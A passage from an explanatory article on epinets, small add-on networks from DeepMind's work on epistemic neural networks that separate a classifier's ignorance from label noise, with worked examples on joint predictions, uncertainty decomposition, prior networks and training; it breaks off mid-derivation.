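# Epinets: separating a neural network's ignorance from noise in the data

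## Why can an ordinary neural network not tell ignorance from noise?

An epinet is a small neural network that developers attach to a larger, conventional one to estimate how much of the larger network's uncertainty comes from having seen too little data. Osband, Wen and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind introduced it in *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021). A conventional network lacks this estimate because it outputs one probability for each possible answer, and the same probability can arise from a question that has no settled answer or from a shortage of examples.

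### Scores, probabilities and log loss

Suppose a network sorts drawings into rabbits and ducks. For each drawing its last layer produces two raw scores, or logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: raise e to the power of each score, then divide by the sum of the results. With logits r and d,

P(rabbit) = exp(r) / (exp(r) + exp(d)).

Softmax turns logits of 2 for rabbit and 0 for duck into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Equal logits give 0.5 each, whether both are 0 or both are 10. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so nothing in training ties the overall level of the logits to the amount of evidence behind a prediction.

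Training adjusts the network's weights to lower its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the observed label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.693, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.303. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues restate the standard result that expected log loss is lowest only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones (*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2017). If half of all people would call a drawing a rabbit, the correct output is 0.5, and training moves the network towards it. For a kind of drawing missing from the training data, though, the loss barely constrains the output, which may be 0.5 or 0.95.

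The usual check on such probabilities is calibration. When a calibrated two-class classifier gives a class a probability of 0.8, the input belongs to that class about 80% of the time, as Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) explain in *CalArena*, a benchmark of methods for correcting probabilities after training. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the networks of the time were overconfident. The average confidence of a 110-layer image classifier was well above its accuracy, while the two were close for an older five-layer design. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a single number fitted on held-out data. Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 experiments and still describe modern classifiers as often poorly calibrated. However, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, cites evidence that newer architectures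 often need less correction than the ones that first prompted this research.

Even perfect calibration would not show whether a prediction is uncertain because of ignorance or noise, because calibration is a property of groups of predictions. Suppose a network gives each of 200 drawings a 0.5 probability of being a rabbit. For 100 of them, people split evenly between rabbit and duck. For the other 100, everybody agrees: half are plain rabbits and half are plain ducks, drawn in a style absent from the network's training data. If one person labels each drawing, about 100 of the 200 labels will be "rabbit", as calibration requires. Gillis and Trappenberg make the same point about correction methods in general, which fix the scale of the confidence but do not by themselves make it respond to missing knowledge.

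### Chance and missing knowledge

The two kinds of uncertainty in that pile of drawings are called aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric ("relating to chance") uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the outcome itself, and it remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. Epistemic ("relating to knowledge") uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and people usually expect it to shrink with more data.

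*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) uses two examples to contrast noise with ignorance. Before a coin toss, even the best possible model can give only probabilities for heads and tails. Someone who speaks no Swahili may also be evenly split on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle the question. A percentage alone doesn't show how firm the estimate is. In an example the paper borrows from weather forecasting, a forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can offer 20% as a best guess from scant records.

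Whether uncertainty counts as ignorance (epistemic) or noise (aleatoric) depends on what one chooses to measure. Henning (2026) points out in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a coin obeys mechanics. The uncertainty is aleatoric for a model that receives no measurements of the throw, but it becomes epistemic if the model receives them, because the model then needs data to learn the physics. The same could happen with the drawings if the network also received facts about the person who labels them. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly call the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. It holds relative to a given set of inputs and class of models.

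The source of the uncertainty matters to someone who can decline to answer, wait or gather more data, though Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that it may not matter to someone who has to answer at once. Paying for another thousand labelled drawings makes sense if the network has seen too few, but is mostly a waste if people disagree about how to label them.

### Two labels for one drawing

Osband and colleagues use a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck to show what information is missing. They imagine a network that predicts how a random person would label the drawing and gives each class a probability of 0.5. People might be evenly divided, or they might all agree, in which case more training would lead the network to predict a single class. The network's marginal prediction, meaning its prediction for one label of one input, is the same in both cases.

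The situations separate once the prediction covers two labels, given to the same drawing by two random people. If people disagree, the four possible pairs are equally likely:

| | Second label: rabbit | Second label: duck |
|---|---|---|
| First label: rabbit | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First label: duck | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If everybody agrees and the network merely lacks the data to tell on which animal, mixed pairs cannot occur:

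| | Second label: rabbit | Second label: duck |
|---|---|---|
| First label: rabbit | 0.5 | 0 |
| First label: duck | 0 | 0.5 |

Every row and every column in both tables adds up to 0.5, so no test on single labels can tell the tables apart. They differ in how the first label affects the probability of the second. After one "rabbit" label, the probability that the next label is also "rabbit" stays at 0.5 if people disagree, but rises to 1 if the network lacks data.

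Each table is a joint prediction, meaning a probability distribution over several labels taken together. An ordinary network does not produce one. The obvious way to get one from it is to multiply its marginal predictions:

P(first label, second label) = P(first label) × P(second label).

With 0.5 for each class, the product is 0.25 in every cell. The network always produces this table, which describes people who disagree about the label, however little data it was trained on. Multiplication treats the labels as independent, but they are not independent when one unknown fact governs both, so an ordinary network cannot distinguish ignorance from noise.

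The gap widens as the number of labels grows. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two beliefs about a coin. One is that each toss independently comes up heads with probability 2/3. The other is that the coin either always lands heads (probability 2/3) or always lands tails (probability 1/3). Under both beliefs, any single toss has a 1/3 chance of tails. Ten tails in a row have a probability of 1/59,049 under the first belief and 1/3 under the second. Joint log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a joint prediction gave to the labels that occurred. If ten tails come up, it is 10.99 for the first belief and 1.10 for the second.

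Telling ignorance from noise can lead to better decisions. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes a choice between a fair coin and a coin that always lands the same way, but is equally likely to be all heads or all tails. The aim is to collect heads. On a single toss the coins are equally good. Over ten tosses, the fair coin yields five heads on average, while someone who tries the unknown coin first, keeps it after heads and switches to the fair one after tails can expect 7.25. That plan relies on the first toss of the unknown coin showing how later tosses will land, and only a joint prediction of the tosses captures that link.

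The labels can also belong to different inputs. Wen and colleagues imagine a service that recommends two films to a viewer who is equally likely to be either of two types, but the service doesn't know which. Two of the available films are divisive. Each type loves a different one and dislikes the other, so each film has a 0.5 chance of pleasing the viewer. Two milder films each have a 0.62 chance. If the service picks films by their marginal predictions, it recommends the mild pair, and more than one time in ten the viewer likes neither. If it recommends the divisive pair instead, the viewer is almost certain to like one of them.

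### Dividing the uncertainty into two numbers

To produce a joint prediction like the one for missing data, a system needs several versions of its predictor, each consistent with the data it has seen. It multiplies the label probabilities within each version, then averages the products over the versions. Disagreement between versions makes the labels dependent in the joint prediction.

The same set of versions lets one put a number on each kind of uncertainty. The usual yardstick is entropy, which for a distribution p is minus the sum of p × ln p over the classes. It is 0 when one class has probability 1, and for two classes it peaks at 0.693 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) when each has 0.5. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) set out the split in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*:

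entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the versions + mutual information.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy is the uncertainty that remains after picking a version, and it counts as aleatoric. Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about the label from learning which version is right, and it counts as epistemic. As Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) explain in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, mutual information is large when the versions give meaningfully different distributions and zero when they all agree.

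Three cases illustrate the formula. Each has two equally likely versions of the predictor, whose probabilities for "rabbit" average 0.5.

| Probability of "rabbit" in the two versions | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Chance that two labels agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.82 |

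The versions at 0.5 and 0.5 reproduce the table for people who disagree, and those at 1 and 0 reproduce the one for missing data. Real predictions mostly resemble the mixed case, where each version alone has an entropy of 0.325 because a few people say "duck" even for a drawing that most call a rabbit. Subtracting 0.325 from 0.693 leaves 0.368 for the disagreement between versions. Two labels match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 under either version, so the average is also 0.82.

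Depeweg and colleagues give a parallel formula for variance, which suits numerical outcomes:

total variance = average variance within the versions + variance of the versions' means.

If we code "rabbit" as 1 and "duck" as 0, the total variance is 0.25 in all three cases. For the versions at 0.9 and 0.1, the variance within each is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the means each lie 0.4 from 0.5, which adds 0.4² = 0.16. In the joint prediction, two "rabbit" labels in a row have probability (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41, which is 0.16 more than the 0.25 they would have if the labels were independent. With this coding, epistemic variance equals the covariance between two labels for the same drawing.

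The two formulas divide the total differently. In the mixed case, the epistemic share is 53% by entropy and 64% by variance. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) shows that both formulas follow from one principle and differ because they score predictions with different losses. For continuous outcomes, two versions can also have the same mean and variance but place their probability in different regions. Variance misses this disagreement, so Guilhoto and colleagues prefer mutual information for such outcomes.

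An early experiment by Depeweg and colleagues shows that the split can be useful. They drew 750 training points in three clusters from a wavy curve whose noise varied from place to place, leaving few points in the gaps between clusters. Total uncertainty failed to identify the regions where more data would help, but the epistemic part rose in the gaps. They then used each measure to choose new training points on three toy problems, none with more than a handful of input dimensions. Using the epistemic part gave clearly better predictions on two of the problems and about equal ones on the third. The entropy formula has since become one of the most influential in the field, although Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that its terms can be poor estimates of what people take them to measure.

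### Older ways to get several versions

Everything above requires multiple versions of the predictor. The most principled source is a Bayesian neural network, which keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed setting. The designer chooses a prior distribution, Bayes' rule combines it with the training data to give a posterior, and each draw from the posterior is one version of the predictor. The network's prediction is the average over these draws. Practitioners can compute the exact posterior only for the simplest networks, so they approximate it for the rest. A common approximation doubles the number of trainable parameters and tends to explore only weights near a single solution, even though very different weights would fit the data equally well. Gillis and Trappenberg report that, in practice, Bayesian networks have consistently done worse than a much cruder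 method.

That method is the ensemble. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train the same network several times on the same data, each time from a different random start and with the examples in a different order, and average the predicted probabilities. Each trained version is called a member, or particle. Different starts lead to different solutions, which is the leading explanation of why ensembles work so well. Gillis and Trappenberg call ensembles the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning.

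The drawback is that an ensemble of M networks takes M times the computation, memory and storage of one. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended five members by default, and five remains common. That is manageable for a small image classifier but can be impractical when a single training run already takes a lot of computation. According to Osband and colleagues, joint predictions also improve with more members, but practical ensembles often have ten or fewer.

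Sharing most of the weights between ensemble members reduces the resources needed, but the members may become too similar. BatchEnsemble keeps one set of weights and gives each member only two extra vectors per layer. Gillis and Trappenberg cite work from 2026 which found that its members were nearly identical as functions. If the versions agree everywhere, the epistemic part is near zero everywhere, even on drawings unlike anything in the training data. A method that uses fewer resources therefore has to make its versions disagree where data are missing. The DeepMind team proposed keeping a single large network and adding a small component that generates the versions, with a random input to select among them. The team says this takes less computation than two ensemble members.

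## What is an epinet made of, and what does its random index do?

Osband and colleagues call this random input the epistemic index and write it as z. An epistemic neural network (ENN) computes an output f(x, z) from an input x and an index z, whereas a conventional network computes f(x) from x alone. The ENN's definition includes a fixed probability distribution for drawing z, called the reference distribution. Each value of z selects one version of the predictor. Training changes the weights but not the reference distribution, so the weights determine how much the output varies with z.

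Many older methods fit this definition. An ensemble of K networks is an ENN whose index is a whole number from 1 to K, each equally likely, and f(x, z) is the output of network z. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units on each pass, is an ENN whose index lists those units. An ordinary network is also an ENN, one whose output doesn't change with z. In DeepMind's open-source code library, an ENN is little more than a function of weights, x and z, together with a routine that draws z. For an epinet, z is a vector of independent Gaussian random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

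### One index for all the labels

In an ENN, averaging over versions of the predictor means averaging over z, so the joint prediction for several inputs is an integral:

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ p(y₁ | x₁, z) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, z) dP(z).

Here p(y | x, z) is the probability that softmax assigns to label y from the logits f(x, z), and dP(z) weights each z by the reference distribution. In practice, programs approximate the integral by averaging over a finite number of draws of z. Osband and colleagues used 1,000 draws in their main image tests.

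The same z appears in every factor, even when the inputs differ. This links the labels, because a version that favours "rabbit" for the first drawing may also favour it for the second. Drawing a fresh z for each label would give only the product of the marginal predictions.

### Base network, learnable network and prior network

An epinet leaves the base network's structure as it is and adds two terms to its output:

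f(x, z) = μ(x) + σᴸ(sg[φ(x)], z) + σᴾ(sg[φ(x)], z).

The base network provides its usual logits, μ(x), and a set of features, φ(x). Features are numbers it computes on the way to its answer, typically the outputs of its last hidden layer. The learnable network is σᴸ. The prior network, σᴾ, has random weights that never change, and it makes the predictions differ across values of z before any training.

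The symbol sg stands for "stop gradient". Training computes how the loss would change with each weight (the gradient) and adjusts the weights accordingly. Without the stop gradient, part of that calculation would run back from the epinet through φ(x), and training the epinet would alter the features. The stop gradient treats the features as constants, so the loss affects the base network's weights only through μ(x). Those weights can still change, because the base network may train at the same time as the epinet on a loss computed from the sum of all three terms. The learnable network can use only the distinctions between inputs that the features preserve.

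Inside the learnable network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network in which each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and, in these designs, replaces a negative result with zero. This MLP, g, takes the features and z together. Its output is a matrix with one row for each component of z and one column for each class, and multiplying by z turns the matrix into logits:

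σᴸ(φ, z) = g(φ, z)ᵀ z.

The product is the first row of g's output times the first component of z, plus the second row times the second component, and so on. If g did not take z as an input, the logits would be a linear function of z and would follow a Gaussian distribution. Feeding z into g allows the distribution to have other shapes. When every component of z is zero, the product and the priors that Osband and colleagues use are both zero, which leaves the base network's prediction.

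### One drawing, three draws of z

Suppose an epinet with a two-number index z classifies a drawing in an unfamiliar style. The base network's logits are 1 for rabbit and 0 for duck, so it gives "rabbit" a probability of 0.731. To keep the arithmetic short, assume the learnable and prior networks' matrices are the same for every z. The learnable network's matrix has rows (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), and the prior network's has rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1).

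For z = (1, −1), the prior network contributes 1 × (1.5, −0.5) − 1 × (−0.5, 1) = (2, −1.5). The learnable network contributes (−1, 0.5) by the same rule. Adding both to the base logits gives (2, −1), and softmax turns these into 0.953 for "rabbit". Two more draws give quite different answers:

| z | Base logits | Learnable network | Prior network | Total logits | P(rabbit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
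| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0.5) | (2, −1.5) | (2, −1) | 0.953 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0, 0.25) | (0.5, 0.25) | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.731 |
| (−1.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.75) | (−2.5, 1.25) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.269 |

The three probabilities average 0.651. The probability that two labels of this drawing are both "rabbit" is the average of the three squared probabilities, 0.505. If the labels were independent, it would be 0.651² = 0.424. Over many random draws of the index, the average probability of "rabbit" would be about 0.68, so the epinet also makes the marginal prediction a little less confident than the base network's 0.731.

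If the learnable network's matrix were the negative of the prior network's, the two contributions would cancel and the answer would be 0.731 for every z. Training pushes the epinet towards this cancellation where there are many examples.

The index also links the predictions for different drawings. In the table, the rabbit logit exceeds the duck logit by 1 + z₁ − z₂. If this gap is z₁ − z₂ for a second drawing, its probabilities of "rabbit" under the same three draws are 0.881, 0.5 and 0.119, which rise and fall with those of the first. Averaged over the three draws, the chance that both drawings get the label "rabbit" is 0.412, compared with 0.325 if the labels were independent. If the gap for a third drawing is z₁ + z₂, it is independent of the first drawing's gap over many draws, so learning the label of one of these two drawings would not change the prediction for the other.

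As long as the matrices do not depend on z, the covariance between two gaps is the dot product of their coefficients. It is (1, −1) · (1, −1) = 2 for the first and second drawings, and (1, −1) · (1, 1) = 0 for the first and third. If the index had only one number, the coefficients would be single numbers, and any two gaps that varied would be perfectly correlated, either positively or negatively. An epinet therefore needs an index with more than one component to represent unrelated uncertainties.

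### The two published designs

Osband and colleagues built one epinet for the Neural Testbed, their benchmark of synthetic two-class problems whose labels come from small random networks. They built another for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The base network for ImageNet is a ResNet, a standard image classifier.

| | Neural Testbed | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Base network | MLP with two hidden layers of 50 units; trains together with the epinet | ResNet with 50, 101, 152 or 200 layers; already trained, then frozen |
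| Features | Last hidden layer and the raw input | Last hidden layer |
| Index dimension | 8 | 30 |
| Learnable network | Two hidden layers of 15 units | One hidden layer of 50 units |
| Prior network, part on features | None | Random network with the same structure as the learnable one |
| Prior network, part on raw input | 8 MLPs, each with two hidden layers of 5 units | 30 small convolutional networks |

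Both designs include a prior that works directly on the raw input. It has one small network for each component of z, and adds up their logits after multiplying each set by its own component:

α × (z₁p₁(x) + z₂p₂(x) + … + z_D p_D(x)).

Here pᵢ(x) is the output of the i-th small network, D is the index dimension and α is a scale. Osband and colleagues adjusted α to the problem on the Testbed, while a scale of 1 worked well on ImageNet. The small networks for ImageNet are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the picture. They are crude, with only four filters in the first layer, each 10 pixels square and moving five pixels at a time. Even so, they give the epinet information that may be missing from the features. If two photographs had identical features, the base and learnable networks would produce the same outputs for both at every z, and only a prior that takes the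 pixels as input could produce different ones.

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of much smaller pictures, the team reduced the index dimension to 20 and used smaller filters. *TerraBind* (2026) describes a system that predicts how strongly molecules bind to their targets, using an epinet with a much larger, 256-dimensional index. The epinet's prior is a single small MLP with frozen random weights.

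Random networks may not be the best choice of prior. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, fitted ENNs with ten index values to a curve whose training points lay in clusters. When the priors were random MLPs, the versions nearly agreed in the gaps between clusters. These MLPs were close to straight lines over the whole range, so the points on either side of a gap largely determined the versions' predictions inside it. When the priors were made of random cosine waves, the versions differed, and the difference grew with distance from the data. But the test suited the cosine waves, because they approximate a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) and the curve was sampled from one.

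Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, reached a similar conclusion about epinets themselves. They point out that the standard prior on features is roughly piecewise linear before training, which poorly matches properties that change abruptly from one molecule to the next. They instead trained the prior network in advance to imitate random samples from a modified Gaussian process, then froze it. They also dropped the base network so that predictions could be lopsided rather than spread evenly around a central estimate. On synthetic problems with 1 to 64 input dimensions, the choice of prior made little difference to marginal predictions, but the pretrained prior consistently did well on joint ones. Here too, the test functions came from the kind of process that the prior had learned to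 imitate. The two experiments are good evidence that the prior's shape matters, but weaker evidence about which shape to use when the true process is unknown.

### How epinets differ from Bayesian networks

In a Bayesian neural network, each version is a different draw of the base network's weights. Osband and colleagues prove that an ENN with the same base network can reproduce any Bayesian neural network, but that a Bayesian neural network cannot reproduce every ENN.

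The first half of the proof turns the index into weights. Suppose the base network has a single weight, and the Bayesian network gives it a Gaussian distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. Drawing z from a standard Gaussian and setting the weight to 2 + 0.5z gives the same distribution, so f(x, z) = (2 + 0.5z)x is an equivalent ENN. For many weights that depend on one another, the proof uses a known construction, the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement, to build such a map one weight at a time.

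A linear model is enough for the second half. Let the base network be f(x) = θᵀx, where θ is its vector of weights, and consider the ENN

f(x, z) = θᵀx + cz,

where c is one more trainable number. When x is zero, the base network outputs zero whatever its weights are, but the ENN outputs cz. No distribution over θ can reproduce that variation.

The counterexample works because the base network has no intercept. If it had one, a Bayesian network could vary the intercept and match the ENN exactly. The theorem therefore mainly shows that an ENN's versions need not correspond to different weights of the base network, rather than that ENNs are more powerful. An epinet's versions all share the same base prediction, and each adds the output of a separate small network to it.

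*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), a later DeepMind paper, points out that ENNs do not generally update by Bayes' rule. The definition of an ENN does not ensure that the spread across z has the right size, so Osband and colleagues judge an ENN by the quality of its joint predictions. The equations also do not ensure that the spread represents ignorance. Osband and colleagues observe that an existing method for modelling noise in labels has the same mathematical form as a particular epinet. Whether variation with z reflects missing knowledge or noise must therefore depend on how the network is trained as well as on its architecture.

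### Where the design came from

The prior network comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) pointed out that if the program has never received a reward, all the members of an ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, even in situations the program has never tried. To address this, they gave each member its own fixed random network. Member k predicts pₖ(x) + gₖ(x), where pₖ never changes and gₖ trains until the sum fits the data. Each member also trains on a slightly different version of the data, made by adding noise or randomly resampling the examples. This still requires training a separate network for each member.

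*Hypermodels* supplied a way to get an unlimited number of versions from one set of trained weights. Dwaracherla, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Hypermodels for Exploration*, trained a function that converts z into all the weights of a base model. The simplest such function is linear:

θ = a + Bz.

An ensemble is the special case in which a is zero and z has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so z selects one column of B. With a Gaussian z, every draw gives a new model. Dwaracherla and colleagues proved that a linear hypermodel can represent essentially any distribution over functions if the base model is a neural network. They too split the model into a fixed prior part and a trainable part. But B is large, because it has a row for every weight in the base model and a column for every component of z. With a million weights and a 30-dimensional index, B would have 30 million entries. An epinet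 avoids this because its matrix acts on the outputs, so the number of columns depends on the number of classes, not on the size of the base network.

*Parameterized Indexed Value Function for Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Xiong and Dwaracherla, 2020) had already applied a random index z to the output. It used one network for the mean ν of a predicted value and a second for the uncertainty m, and computed ν + m × z. This closely resembles a base network plus an epinet, but z was a single Gaussian number, so predictions for different inputs varied in lockstep.

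Researchers still use the 2018 form. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes an ENN that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a reward. It contains 100 pairs of small networks, with one fixed and one trainable network per pair, and the index is the number of the pair to use.

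## How is an epinet trained, and why does it come to disagree where data are missing?

Osband and colleagues train an epinet much as others train an ordinary classifier, by lowering log loss on single labels. The network gives no prediction until z has a value, so training draws many values of z and fits the labels under each one. For an example with input x and label y, the loss at index z is

loss(x, y, z) = −ln p(y | x, z) + λ × (sum of the squared trainable weights).

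The first term is the log loss of the version of the predictor that z selects. The rest is weight decay, a penalty of strength λ that pulls the trainable weights towards zero. It does not apply to the prior network's fixed weights.

### One training step

Each step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of examples from the training data.
2. Draw several values of z from the reference distribution.
3. Compute the loss for every pairing of an example with an index value, and average the results.
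4. Compute the gradient of that average and adjust the trainable weights.

On the synthetic problems of the Neural Testbed, each training step used a batch of 100 examples and drew eight values of the index z, as many as z has components. The step then averaged the resulting 800 log losses. Each step drew new values of z, so training gradually covered the whole reference distribution rather than a fixed set of values. In DeepMind's code library, a wrapper can apply this averaging to any loss defined for one index value.

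On the Testbed, the base network and the epinet were trained together from the first step on the same averaged loss, so the base network learned to fit the labels while the epinet varied the base network's logits.

For ImageNet, the team trained the ResNets for 90 passes over the data and then froze them. It then trained only the learnable network, for nine passes with five draws of z per step. Five draws give a rough estimate of an average over a 30-dimensional index, but the errors even out over many steps. Since the frozen network already fits most of the labels, the learnable network mainly learns to cancel the variation that the prior network adds.

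The ImageNet recipe also smooths the labels. Each wrong class has a target probability of 0.1 divided by the number of classes, and the observed class has a target of about 0.9.

### The loss itself favours agreement

This procedure leads to good joint predictions even though the loss scores each label separately and doesn't reward disagreement between versions. Suppose two versions give "rabbit" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the label is "rabbit". Their log losses average 1.204, compared with 0.693 for two versions that both give 0.5. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, but disagreement raises the loss because training averages the losses rather than the probabilities.

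For any example, if the average prediction stays fixed, the loss is lowest when all the versions make the same prediction. The learnable network typically starts with outputs close to zero, so without a prior network the versions would begin nearly identical, and minimizing the loss would not drive them apart. Any disagreement that remains after training must come mainly from the prior network.

### What remains of the prior

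A small example shows how training can cancel the prior for some inputs but not others. Suppose drawings come in two styles, ink and chalk, and the index z is either 1 or −1. The base network gives both classes equal logits. The prior network adds 2z to the rabbit logit in both styles, and the learnable network adds a × z for ink and b × z for chalk, with a and b starting at zero. Before training, the probability of "rabbit" in either style is therefore 0.88 when z = 1 and 0.12 when z = −1.

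The training data contain only ink drawings, and people split evenly on whether they are rabbits. For the version with z = 1, the rabbit logit exceeds the duck logit by 2 + a. The average log loss is 1.127 when a is 0 and falls to its minimum of 0.693 when a reaches −2. The version with z = −1 leads to the same value of a. No training example depends on b, so the log loss never changes it, and weight decay holds it at zero. If we ignore the small effect of weight decay on a, the trained network predicts:

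| Style | P(rabbit) for z = 1 | P(rabbit) for z = −1 | Average | P(two labels are both "rabbit") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Chalk | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The marginal predictions are the same, but the joint predictions differ. The versions agree that ink drawings are ambiguous but disagree about chalk drawings, which the network has never seen. A loss on single labels produced this difference because it trained the learnable network to cancel the prior for ink but not for chalk.

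In their 2018 paper on randomized priors, Osband and colleagues argued that the members of an ensemble will agree at the observed data if the trainable networks are flexible enough. Elsewhere, the members' predictions depend on how the trainable networks and the priors generalise. Wang-Henderson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to epinets. They regard an additive prior as a key part of the design because the loss encourages the versions to agree only near the training data.

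The example was simple because each style had its own trainable number. If the learnable network had used one number for both styles, cancelling the prior for ink would also have cancelled it for chalk, and the versions would have agreed about chalk drawings despite having no data on them. Real networks fall between these two cases. What the learnable network learns at one input carries over to similar inputs, and the disagreement at a new input is the part of the prior that this carry-over doesn't cancel. In the curve-fitting test by Diaz-Bone and colleagues, the priors were nearly straight lines, and the carry-over cancelled almost all of them where data were missing.

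Versions of a classifier can also agree in their probabilities without cancelling the prior. If everybody labels ink drawings "rabbit", the log loss keeps falling as the rabbit logit grows. The gap between the logits might end up at 6 in one version and 10 in another, but their probabilities for "rabbit" are then 0.998 and 0.99995. Label smoothing limits this effect, because the loss then rises once the probability of the observed class goes much above 0.9.

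Diaz-Bone and colleagues also tested cancellation on its own. On eight standard regression datasets, they trained one network to predict the outcome and a separate one to cancel the random priors at the training inputs, without using the outcomes. They held out the middle third of each dataset along one input dimension. They then scored how reliably the remaining disagreement was higher for held-out points with large errors than for familiar points, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Priors made of random cosine waves scored 0.84 on average, random multilayer perceptrons 0.75, and an ensemble trained on resampled data 0.73.

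However, the ensemble's uncertainty correlated more strongly with the size of the errors, averaging 0.30 against 0.18 for both kinds of prior. Leftover disagreement can therefore flag unfamiliar inputs well but rank errors poorly.

Theoretical work supports the idea that an uncancelled random function can measure ignorance. Random network distillation trains a network to imitate a fixed random network at the training inputs and treats the remaining error as a sign of novelty. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble with the same architecture. Matching a Bayesian posterior instead required a specially constructed random target. Infinitely wide networks don't learn new features, so these results are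 only a guide to real networks. The analysis of the posterior also assumes that the labels contain no noise.

### Giving each version its own data

Noise affects how much we can learn from a set of labels. Suppose ten people label a drawing, and before seeing their answers we consider every share of "rabbit" voters equally likely. The posterior standard deviation of that share is 0.08 if all ten say "rabbit" and 0.14 if they split five to five. The versions should therefore differ more where the labels are noisy, but cancellation alone doesn't ensure this, because every version fits the same labels.

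The bootstrap is a standard statistical remedy that involves recomputing an estimate on many random variations of the data to see how much it changes. Osband and colleagues describe two ways to do this with an epinet, both of which tie the variation to z. They give each training example i a fixed random vector cᵢ of length 1, with as many components as z. The dot product cᵢ · z then follows a standard Gaussian distribution when z is random.

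One method leaves out examples. At index z, the loss includes example i only if

cᵢ · z > Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p. Each example is therefore missing for a fraction p of all index values. When p is 0.5, the threshold is zero, and each version trains on about half of the data. The versions at z and −z train on opposite halves, while versions with similar z train on nearly the same examples.

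The bootstrap, which leaves out some examples, has the most effect where labels conflict. If four people all call a drawing a rabbit, dropping two labels doesn't change the answer, but if two of them call it a duck, dropping two can leave only rabbits, only ducks or one of each. The bootstrap can't create uncertainty where there are no data to leave out, so it can supplement the prior network but not replace it.

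The other method is for numerical outcomes and adds noise to the targets. In place of the observed yᵢ, the version at index z trains on

yᵢ + σ × (cᵢ · z),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the data. A given version gets the same disturbance every time it trains on example i. This consistency is essential. If training added fresh noise at every step, the noise would average out and leave no lasting difference between versions.

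The team's classifiers for the Testbed and ImageNet used neither method. Osband and colleagues point out that image benchmarks have little noise for the bootstrap to represent, because people almost always give identical images the same label. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses perturbed targets. It trains an epinet with a squared loss based on them to estimate the value of actions from a fixed record of past behaviour.

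### A linear case with an exact answer

Osband and colleagues prove that perturbed targets lead to the correct posterior in a linear setting. They assume that the outcome is a linear function of the input x plus Gaussian noise, with a Gaussian prior on the unknown coefficients, and that the base, learnable and prior networks are all linear in x. If training minimises the perturbed squared loss exactly, the distribution of predictions across values of the index z approaches the Bayesian posterior as the dimension of z grows.

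The simplest case has one unknown number. Let ν be the average rating people would give a drawing for how much it resembles a rabbit. Before any data, ν has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of N people gives a rating yᵢ equal to ν plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. In the theorem's terms, these are N observations at x = 1.

For Gaussian distributions, Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior by adding the precisions (1 divided by the variance) of the prior and the ratings. The prior and each of the N ratings have precision 1, so the posterior has precision N + 1 and variance 1/(N + 1). Its mean is the sum of the ratings divided by N + 1.

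The epinet's prediction for this drawing is

f(z) = ζ + η · z + p · z,

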